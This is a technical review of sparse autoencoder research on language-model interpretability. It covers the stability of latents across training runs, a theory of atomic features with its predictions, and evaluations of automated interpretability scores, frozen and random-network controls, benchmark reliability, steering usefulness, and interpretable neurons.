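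Molecules that share a component have similar directions. Peng and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs was too high, citing a 2025 study by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso which found that a wrong L0 makes the learned directions correlated. In one of those SAEs, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to latents for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. On this view, these latents all contain a San Francisco direction that should have had its own latent. Nobody has retrained those SAEs with a lower penalty to check.

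A latent that reappears in every run need not represent a single feature. If $k$ is too low, autoencoders trained from different seeds may all learn the same mixtures of features, which would then count as stable. Mixtures that share a feature would also have crowded directions, and crowded directions were the most stable ones on Pythia-70M.

Raising $k$ also has drawbacks, such as the collapse at $k = 256$ on Pythia-70M. For the Google model, Peng and colleagues trained a second SAE of width 4,096 with $k = 128$ instead of 32. It matched 72 percent of the original's latents, whereas an SAE with the original $k$ and a new seed matched 87 percent.

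### A test with known features

When two SAEs trained on a real language model disagree, nobody can check which is right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore generated artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features, each with a random direction in 100 dimensions. The features occurred independently, with 20 active on average. The SAEs had the correct width of 3,200 and a target L0 of 20, so neither setting could be the cause of a failure. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's direction.

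In the first version of the data, each feature was active on one input in 160. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, although all three explained about 67 percent of the variance. In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models. TopK then recovered 43 percent, and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, so that score did not reflect how many features each had found.

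Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit of 20 latents per input, which gives it less room than the other designs to reconstruct the data with wrong directions. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The limit was also only approximately right, since the true number of active features was between about 11 and 29 for most inputs.

The fall from 99.9 to 43 percent has a simpler cause. In the uneven data, half the features are each active on fewer than one input in 2,200, so they contribute almost nothing to the loss. The most common 7 to 9 percent of features account for 50 to 60 percent of all activity, and the most common 43 percent account for about 99 percent, so an SAE gains little by learning the rest. Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were common ones.

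The setup is harder than a typical language model in one respect. By the compressed-sensing formula, with the constant of about two that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 200 dimensions. The vectors had only 100, so even someone who knew the dictionary might not have been able to recover the codes from them. The setup is easier in another respect, because its features are independent rather than correlated.

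TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. At $k = 20$, its average similarity to the true features was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. On Gemma 2 2B, however, TopK SAEs with partly random, frozen weights remained competitive with fully trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's lead is an artifact of their simplified data. The benchmark result suggests that correlations between features aren't enough to remove that lead.

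### The atomic theory

Instability might seem to show that there is no true list of features to find. Peng and colleagues argue that such a list could exist even though SAEs disagree, because each SAE finds only part of it. Their theory starts from one postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation vector is exactly

$$x = Az$$

where $A$ contains $M$ fixed directions and $z$ has at most $K$ non-zero entries, none of them negative. The directions must also satisfy the lower half of restricted isometry, which guarantees that no two such codes give the same vector. Peng and colleagues call the directions and their features atoms.

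The first theorem concerns other dictionaries that describe the same vectors exactly. It assumes that the data are rich, meaning roughly that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together in enough different proportions. Then:

- No dictionary of any size can manage with fewer than $K$ active directions on every input.
- A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ active directions on some input.
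- A dictionary with $M$ directions and at most $K$ active is the atomic one, apart from the order of its directions.

The factor of two is easiest to see when $K = 1$, where every vector is a multiple of one atom. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions can't give each atom its own, so it has to build at least one atom from two directions. For larger $K$, the proof links each atom to the directions needed to rebuild it. If the smaller dictionary never used $2K$ directions at once, any $K$ atoms would together be linked to fewer than $2K$ directions. A counting argument shows that each atom could then be paired with a different direction, which is impossible with fewer than $M$ directions.

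For almost every choice of atoms, the penalty is far larger than a factor of two. A second theorem implies that in 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary that has 10 percent fewer directions but is still overcomplete needs at least 411 of them active on some input. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and published proofs checked by the program Lean.

The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries. An SAE with more latents than there are atoms can still contain composed features such as "red triangle", because adding them leaves the maximum number of active latents at $K$.

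### The recovery principle

Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active. An SAE of width $m$ then recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M$$

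Here $T(m)$ is the average number of active atoms that a dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms would leave out, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so wider SAEs recover more atoms and keep the ones that narrower SAEs found.

Peng and colleagues explain why a small dictionary shouldn't include words for common combinations to save space. Their example is a person who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would describe the scene in one word instead of two. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the lone tree would take two words instead of one. The argument works only if trees sometimes occur without sidewalks, so the theorem requires that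 no atom always accompanies another.

The proof makes this precise in three steps:

1. A dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms has an error of at most about $K\,T(m)$. The learned dictionary is assumed to be nearly as good as the best possible one, so its error is small too.
2. Any $K$ atoms that often occur together span a $K$-dimensional subspace. To reconstruct the vectors in it, the learned dictionary must contain $K$ directions that span almost the same subspace.
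3. An atom belongs to many such sets, and its own direction is all that their subspaces have in common. The matching sets of learned directions therefore also share exactly one direction, which must be close to the atom's.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1.6, an SAE 256 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only about eight times as many atoms. For $K = 32$, the formulas in the proof also put the constant $C$ above $10^{3{,}000}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an SAE of realistic size that leaves out any atoms. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, and Peng and colleagues hope for stronger versions. For now, the principle is better read as a reason for certain predictions than as a guarantee.

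A further theorem covers hierarchies, in which a specific atom never occurs without a general one. A wide enough SAE should have a latent for each, active on the right inputs, though their directions may differ from the true ones. The proof that training favours absorption doesn't apply here because it relies on a sparsity penalty, whereas this theorem lets the code use up to $K$ latents without penalty. The theorem also assumes that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, so the specific latent can't also represent the general direction on every input without sometimes making the general latent's value negative.

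### Three predictions tested

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which has 3,072 dimensions in the Google model and 4,096 in the Nvidia model. The SAE widths ran from 512 to 131,072 in powers of two, and $k$ increased with width from 32 to 128.

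The first prediction is that many latents persist, meaning that they have a match in every larger SAE. At a width of 4,096, 72.6 percent did for the Google model and 69.4 percent for Nvidia's. This is the most favourable of the three widths for which they also tried another seed on the Google model:

| Width | $k$ | Matched with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
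| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At a width of 32,768, more than half of the latents still fail to persist, even though there are only two larger SAEs to match. Persistence also depends on $k$. Setting $k = 128$ lowered it from 72.6 to 58.7 percent at a width of 4,096. Even so, the results show that not every broad latent splits as the SAE grows. The larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. By contrast, clusters from k-means, which assigns each text to one group, got smaller as their number increased.

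The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data share latents for the features common in both data sets. Five SAEs of width 16,384, each trained on a different mix of texts, shared between 26 and 59 percent of their latents in pairwise comparisons. For principal components, the figure was at most 15 percent, with a median of 1 percent. Some of the mixes overlap, so the higher percentages are weaker evidence. Others have no data set in common, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Latents that were common in both mixes were much more likely to have a match, as the theory predicts.

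The third prediction is the most surprising: a general latent lost to splitting should return in a wide enough SAE. To test it, Peng and colleagues used categories with known hierarchies, namely the first letters of words, cities by country and continent, and the classification of species. For each category, they picked the single latent that best identified it. Average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies, general levels included. Words that start with "a" show the loss and return in detail. The table gives the share of test words in each group on which the best latent for "starts with a" was active:

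| Words starting with | Width 512 | Width 2,048 | Width 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ah" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "ab" | 96% | 24% | 95% |
| "ap" | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| "as" | 99% | 39% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words instead of the general latent. At 131,072, the SAE had both the general latent and the specific ones. But $k$ was 32 in the first two SAEs and 128 in the last. When the smaller SAEs also used $k = 128$, the dip disappeared, so width alone didn't bring the latent back. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may come mainly from a $k$ that is too low. If so, raising $k$ could reduce splitting with much less compute than training a very wide SAE.

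### How much instability does the theory explain?

The theory best explains differences between SAEs that have different widths or were trained on different data sets. Two SAEs should agree on the common atoms but can differ on the rare ones. As width increased from 4,096 to 32,768, the share of latents that matched across seeds fell from 87.0 to 54.5 percent, but their number rose from 3,564 to 17,856. This fits the recovery principle, which predicts that the number of recovered atoms will grow but not that their share will stay constant.

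It makes no prediction about the remaining 45 percent at the larger width. These could be rare atoms, of which each SAE finds a different selection, or arbitrary mixtures. The GPT-2 results, in which unstable latents used different axes for the same subspace, suggest that at least some are mixtures. At widths of 16,384 and above, a latent's frequency predicted its persistence well in both embedding models. But on Pythia-70M, frequency was a weak predictor of stability across seeds, though the two studies measured it differently.

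The result depends heavily on the assumption that training finds a dictionary almost as good as the best one. Korznikov and colleagues' data were exact sums of known features, and the SAEs had the right width and average L0, yet three of the four designs failed. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the trained SAEs weren't close to the best dictionary. They left about 30 percent of the variance unexplained, while a dictionary of the right width could have reconstructed the vectors perfectly. But SAEs for language models also leave a good deal of variance unexplained, and nobody knows how close they are to the best dictionary of their size.

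The correct $K$ is unknown for real models as well, and the theorem assumes that exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input. Simulations suggest some tolerance for a wrong $k$, though results were much worse when $k$ was far too low. The tests support the postulate's predictions but don't prove it, because common patterns in the data might produce persistent latents even if activations were only roughly sparse sums. The tests also cover only embeddings of whole texts. Peng and colleagues suggest next testing the activations inside language models, where the other studies found the instability.

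## Do tests show that sparse features are interpretable?

A latent can reappear in every training run and still make no sense to anyone, so researchers test interpretability separately. Most tests measure whether a person or a language model can predict when a latent will be active.

### Human ratings and intruder tests

Bricken and colleagues had one member of their team rate latents and neurons without knowing which was which. A high rating required a confident, specific hypothesis about what the unit responds to, and the hypothesis had to fit the next tokens the unit makes more likely. Polysemantic neurons can seem to respond to only one thing if a rater sees just their strongest activations, so the rater saw examples from 11 levels of activation strength and scored each level separately. The work was slow, and the study covered only 412 levels from 162 latents and neurons.

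Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, proposed a test that needs no written hypothesis. A rater sees five 32-token snippets of text and tries to pick out the intruder. Four snippets activate the latent at about the same strength, and the intruder doesn't activate it. A rater who guessed at random would be right 20 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for a small language model. They averaged 65 percent overall and 78 percent on the strongest activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven.

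Nobody can rate millions of latents by hand, so it matters whether a language model's ratings agree with people's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same 56 latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The model's scores were mostly lower, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns too subtle for people to see. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also found that automated and human scores agreed for SAEs trained on an image model, with captions used in place of the images.

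In a variant of the intruder test, all five snippets activate the latent, but one activates it at a different strength, and the rater has to pick that one out. If a latent only marked whether one thing was present, the rater would have to guess and would be right about 20 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weak activation among the strongest ones 51 percent of the time. So for at least some latents, what the latent represents changes with activation strength, either because the feature comes in degrees or because the weak activations are about something else.

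### Automated scores

Most published scores depend on a written description. One language model reads texts on which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. A second model, the judge, gets the description and some new texts. It then does one of three tasks:

- **Simulation:** predict how active the latent is on each token. The score is the correlation with the real values.
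- **Detection:** decide which texts activate the latent anywhere.
- **Fuzzing:** decide whether the marked tokens in a text are ones that activate the latent.

Simulation is the oldest and most expensive of the three. The other two need only yes-or-no answers.

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, scores detection on 14 texts per latent. Two are the texts with the strongest activations, two more are drawn with a preference for strong activations, and ten are random. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that responds to mentions of Socrates and to mentions of Los Angeles. Suppose the first model sees mostly Socrates texts and writes "mentions of Socrates". Suppose also that three of the four chosen texts mention Socrates, one mentions Los Angeles, and the ten random texts mention neither. The judge is then right on 13 of the 14 texts,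 so the description scores 93 percent even though it leaves out one of the latent's two meanings. It would score 100 percent if the fourth chosen text were also about Socrates.

The description "ancient philosophers" would have done equally well, because Plato is unlikely to appear in ten random texts. Even a judge that always answers "not active" gets ten out of 14 right, or 71 percent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test on one of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found an average of 84 percent, which is much less impressive against a baseline of 71 percent than against the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

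The mix of test texts also changes the score. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 texts that activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 that don't. If 20 of the 50 active texts are about Los Angeles, the same description of the same latent scores 80 percent, and always answering "not active" scores 50 percent. Purely random texts would be a worse test. If the latent is active on 0.01 percent of tokens, ten random fragments of 64 tokens have about a 94 percent chance of containing no active token, in which case a judge that always answers "not active" gets a perfect score for any description.

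Even a perfect score on a fair sample shows only that the description predicts the latent's activity. The language model might not use the latent, or the pattern might come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

### The first comparisons, in 2023

Both groups that introduced SAEs to language models in 2023 compared them with alternatives. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked with the vectors that Pythia-70M passes from layer to layer. They scored 150 latents by simulation, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and GPT-3.5 as the judge. They scored single coordinates, random directions, principal components, and directions from independent component analysis the same way. Independent component analysis looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible.

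SAE latents scored highest on average, by a wide margin in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. Independent component analysis did about as well by layer 4, and in the last layer SAEs were hardly better than any of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in later layers may be harder to describe from the input because their role is to affect the output.

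The scores themselves were modest. These are the first five latents of one SAE, in an arbitrary order, so nobody picked them for looking good:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter W and words starting with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
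| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The best score went to a latent whose own description lists unrelated things. A high correlation evidently doesn't require a single meaning.

Half of the test fragments had been chosen for strong activations, which makes the task easier. With only random fragments, all scores fell, but SAE latents still scored highest. The latents also scored about as well when the dictionary had fewer directions than the activation vector had dimensions, so their interpretability didn't depend on overcompleteness, though the small dictionaries reconstructed less of the activations. Single coordinates were a weak baseline, since Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions.

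Bricken and colleagues compared SAE latents with a stronger baseline, a layer of neurons that each have their own cut-off. The median neuron scored 0 on the human rating scale, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median activation interval for SAE latents scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Latents also did better than neurons in simulations by Claude. In another test, Claude used the description of a latent or neuron to judge whether it makes a given next token more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

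These results persuaded many people that SAEs worked, but did not include a comparison with an SAE that couldn't have learned the right features. Researchers reopened the comparison with neurons in 2026.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues built three such SAEs. Each one keeps some of its parts at or near their random starting values and trains the rest as usual:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay random, and training adjusts only the encoder.
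- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder rows stay random, so each latent responds to a random direction. Training adjusts the thresholds and the dictionary.
- **Softly frozen decoder:** the encoder trains freely, and each dictionary direction can move as long as its cosine similarity to its random start stays at 0.8 or more.

They trained all three on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, alongside ordinary SAEs with the same data, settings and number of latents (73,728). If the standard tests detect real features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than all three.

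Sparse probing picks the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it alone classifies new texts. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" in a statement such as "Paris is in France" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

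The headline results look bad for SAEs. The frozen versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs. On sparse probing it was 0.69 against 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 against 0.72. But these figures come from different frozen SAEs. For the BatchTopK design with an average of 160 active latents, the full results were:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
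|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No frozen SAE matches the trained one on every test. The SAE with a frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing, and the one with a softly frozen decoder matches it on editing, but each does clearly worse on the other test.

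The editing score also has a high baseline. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails completely at the first half of the task and succeeds completely at the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to that. Korznikov and colleagues also tested layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, where the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. These scores are similar mostly because neither kind of SAE worked for editing.

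The probing result is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of the tens of thousands of latents will track a concept by chance, and the test uses the best one. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence about the typical latent. Across all their settings, trained SAEs beat frozen ones by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With three training runs per SAE, the other comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

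### How frozen is softly frozen?

A softly frozen latent must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to that starting direction, but the latent can still turn far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. This is close to the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that at least one latent can align fully with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. This is correct, but a latent doesn't need to align fully with a feature to be useful for detecting or editing it.

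They also tried tighter limits. At a cosine of 0.95, a direction can gain an overlap of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. So letting directions turn helps editing somewhat, but the scores don't depend on it much.

Automated interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, so freezing the encoder is a better test of the scores than freezing the decoder. The softly frozen SAE scored 0.88, but its encoder had trained without restriction. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7, on a test where always answering "not active" scores 0.5. Automated interpretability seems to distinguish learned activity from random activity, but it doesn't show whether the dictionary directions are right.

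Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design and comparing their scores on each test separately. That seems right, especially since their experiments on synthetic data had already shown that an SAE can reconstruct well while missing most of the true features.

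### Autoencoders for untrained networks

Another control scrambles the language model rather than the SAE. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. The team concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

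In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made two kinds of random model, one with the weights from before training and one with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. They scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, in line with the 2023 result. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped.

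The scores did drop almost to chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. The random networks differ from this noise control because a given word enters them as the same vector every time. Words are also sparse, since any one of them is absent from most positions in a text. An SAE can therefore find latents for single words in a network that has learned nothing, and "the word *nature*" is an accurate description of such a latent.

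To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, latents responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. This suggests that trained networks do contain something random ones lack, but the interpretability score doesn't measure it, so a latent for a single word can score as well as a latent for sarcasm, or better.

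Heap and colleagues add that an SAE for a random network may be describing it faithfully, since such a network does preserve the words it receives. They also cite an earlier study of chess-playing networks, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. An untrained network has no simple way to pass on something like a knight fork, because a fork isn't a token.

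### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Some of the differences between SAEs are no larger than the noise in the tests. Chanin ran the *SAEBench* tests five times on one SAE, changing only the test's random seed. For sparse probing with one latent, scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap of 0.03 between trained and frozen SAEs is smaller than that, although averaging over several runs, as Korznikov and colleagues did, reduces the difference needed. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.004 for causal editing.

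Two other tests in the set had worse problems. Both remove the latents most associated with one concept and measure the effect on classifiers. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin recommends dropping these tests.

He then trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, three times each, to see which of 34 scores could reliably distinguish them. Only seven could, and four of those measured only reconstruction. The automated interpretability score wasn't among the seven. On several tests, a different SAE ranked first in each of the three training runs, so a researcher who trained each design once would have chosen among them more or less at random. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five.

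Interpretability scores also vary with the scoring procedure. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices such as the models used and the test setup account for most of the variation in automated interpretability scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined the examples stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. In a fuzzing run there, every active example is a 17-token window with the strongest activation exactly in the middle, while the marks in inactive examples are placed at random. A judge could therefore get some answers right from the position of the marks without reading the description. Simulation scores were higher on the stored snippets than on natural stretches of text for 44 of 49 latents, though the two sets also differed in length and content. A preregistered test confirmed that scores depended on how the examples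 were cut, but it didn't show that this changes which latents rank highest.

### Are the busiest latents the clearest?

An average over latents gives a rarely active latent the same weight as one that contributes to most codes. Zhang and Wang call a latent dominant if it accounts for a large share of the total activity in the codes. In the SAEs they examined, which had at least 4,000 latents each, the ten most frequently active latents contributed a median of 7.8 percent of the activity on an input.

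They also gave the judge a harder task: to order three texts by whether the latent's activity on them is low, medium or high, using only the latent's description. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge was right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest.

The difference is small, and only about 65 percent of the SAEs showed it. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference, while in BatchTopK SAEs accuracy rose steadily from 61.5 percent in the most dominant quarter to 69.9 percent in the least dominant. A wrong order can also come from a vague description rather than a latent with several meanings. But Zhang and Wang found the same tendency without a language model as judge. In 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts, dominant latents were less likely to stay within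 a single concept. Explanations of a model's output that use its most active latents rely on latents that are, if anything, slightly less clear than average.

### Do clearer latents work better?

If a latent stands for a concept, then steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the activation vector, should push the model's text towards that concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs for three language models and compared each SAE's interpretability score with its steering score. A judge rated the steered text on whether it contained the concept, followed the instructions and remained fluent.

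The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was strongest in SAEs with about 50 active latents and absent in those with 520 or more. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about half compared with the best earlier selection method, but steering performance no longer correlated with interpretability.

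One reason could be that interpretability scores concern when a latent is active, while steering depends on how its direction affects later layers. For example, Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They are almost never active together, so any good description would distinguish them. Yet their dictionary directions have a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one to the activation vector changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way.

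Latents can also be very good at detecting a concept in text without being useful for steering. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched ready-made SAEs for latents that match a given concept. Several agents found latents that distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it almost perfectly, but very few of these latents steered the model reliably.

Simpler methods have often beaten SAEs on practical tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were also worse at detecting concepts than baselines such as the difference between the average activation vectors of texts with and without the concept. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results and made SAE research a lower priority,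 though the company released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

### The defenders' replies

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs because it chose and labelled the latents badly. When they used labelled examples for both steps, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. This shows that the dictionaries already contained good steering directions. But using labelled examples removes part of the appeal of SAEs, which are supposed to find and separate concepts without them, and anyone who has the examples could use them for fine-tuning instead.

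Bricken and colleagues had an answer to the random-network problem before it became prominent. An SAE learns only from activation vectors, not from what later layers do with them. If a latent for Hebrew text also makes Hebrew characters more likely as the next token, that effect must come from the language model rather than from the input text. In their one-layer model, the effects of the latents they studied in detail matched the descriptions. Such tests are harder in deep models, where a direction acts through many further layers, and the weak steering results suggest that the match is often poor there.

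The most far-reaching reply is that the critics have tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. *Position* (2025) distinguishes acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Steering and probing require someone to name the concept in advance, so a prompt or a labelled data set can do the job, and may well do it better than an SAE. In discovery, the aim is to find the concept. An auditor may want to know what unexpected property of the input biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher may want to know what in a set of patient records predicts an illness. Neither can write the prompt or label the examples, because they don't yet know what to look for.

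This is a good argument for a more modest use of SAEs. A researcher can check each suggested concept on new data, so a list may be useful even if many of its latents are not. It also matters little to the medical researcher whether a latent reflects the language model or only the records. The auditor has a harder task, because the claim is about the model, and latents from a random network can look equally convincing. Absorbed features and latents that appear in only some training runs are a problem for both, since neither can notice a concept missing from the list. The frozen SAEs would be a useful control here too. If one of them produced as many concepts that were confirmed on new data, training the dictionary would have contributed little.

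## Are learned sparse features better than neurons or written descriptions?

An SAE is a separate network trained to imitate part of a language model, so its mistakes can mislead anyone who uses it to study the model. Two alternatives attracted a lot of attention in 2026. One is to study the model's own neurons, which many researchers had given up on. The other is to train a language model to describe activation vectors in ordinary English.

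### The case for a learned dictionary

The best argument for a learned dictionary is that interpreting a language model's residual stream requires finding better directions than the stream's own coordinates. The residual stream is the vector that the model passes from layer to layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it. The vector's coordinates aren't neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues found them no easier to interpret than random directions.

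The residual stream is also crowded. According to measurements in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Each adds to the residual stream along its own direction, but the stream has only a few thousand dimensions, so these directions have to overlap. This doesn't prove superposition, because many neurons could be adding the same few features, but it leaves little room for every neuron's contribution to stay separate.

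In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that the residual stream has much more need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, a dictionary could be necessary for the residual stream even if neurons are readable.

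### Neurons as the network's own code

A language model's neurons are in the part of each layer called the MLP. Each neuron has an activation $a_i$ and a fixed output vector $w_i$, and the MLP adds the following sum to the residual stream:

$$a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_n w_n$$

An MLP's output has the same form as $Dz$, with the neurons' output vectors as the dictionary and their activations as the code. An MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the dictionary is overcomplete. It reconstructs the MLP's output exactly and needs no separate training.

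Nothing like a sparsity penalty pushes neuron activations to zero. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums of the input, one of which first passes through a smooth variant of the ReLU. The product is rarely exactly zero and can be negative. Researchers often study a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call them its two poles. For neurons to work as a sparse code, most activations would have to be small enough to ignore, and the large ones would have to be interpretable.

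### Were the famous neurons misread?

Nick Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, worked on some of the early studies that made neurons look tangled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread the evidence.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Its best-known polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Another example was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

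His retraining experiments are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after he added later improvements to the architecture, keeping the network's size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This is not what we would expect if networks combined unrelated features when they ran out of neurons, because the small versions should then have mixed them the most.

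Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings alongside its old ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles had one main function and another 7 percent had two related functions. Some 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

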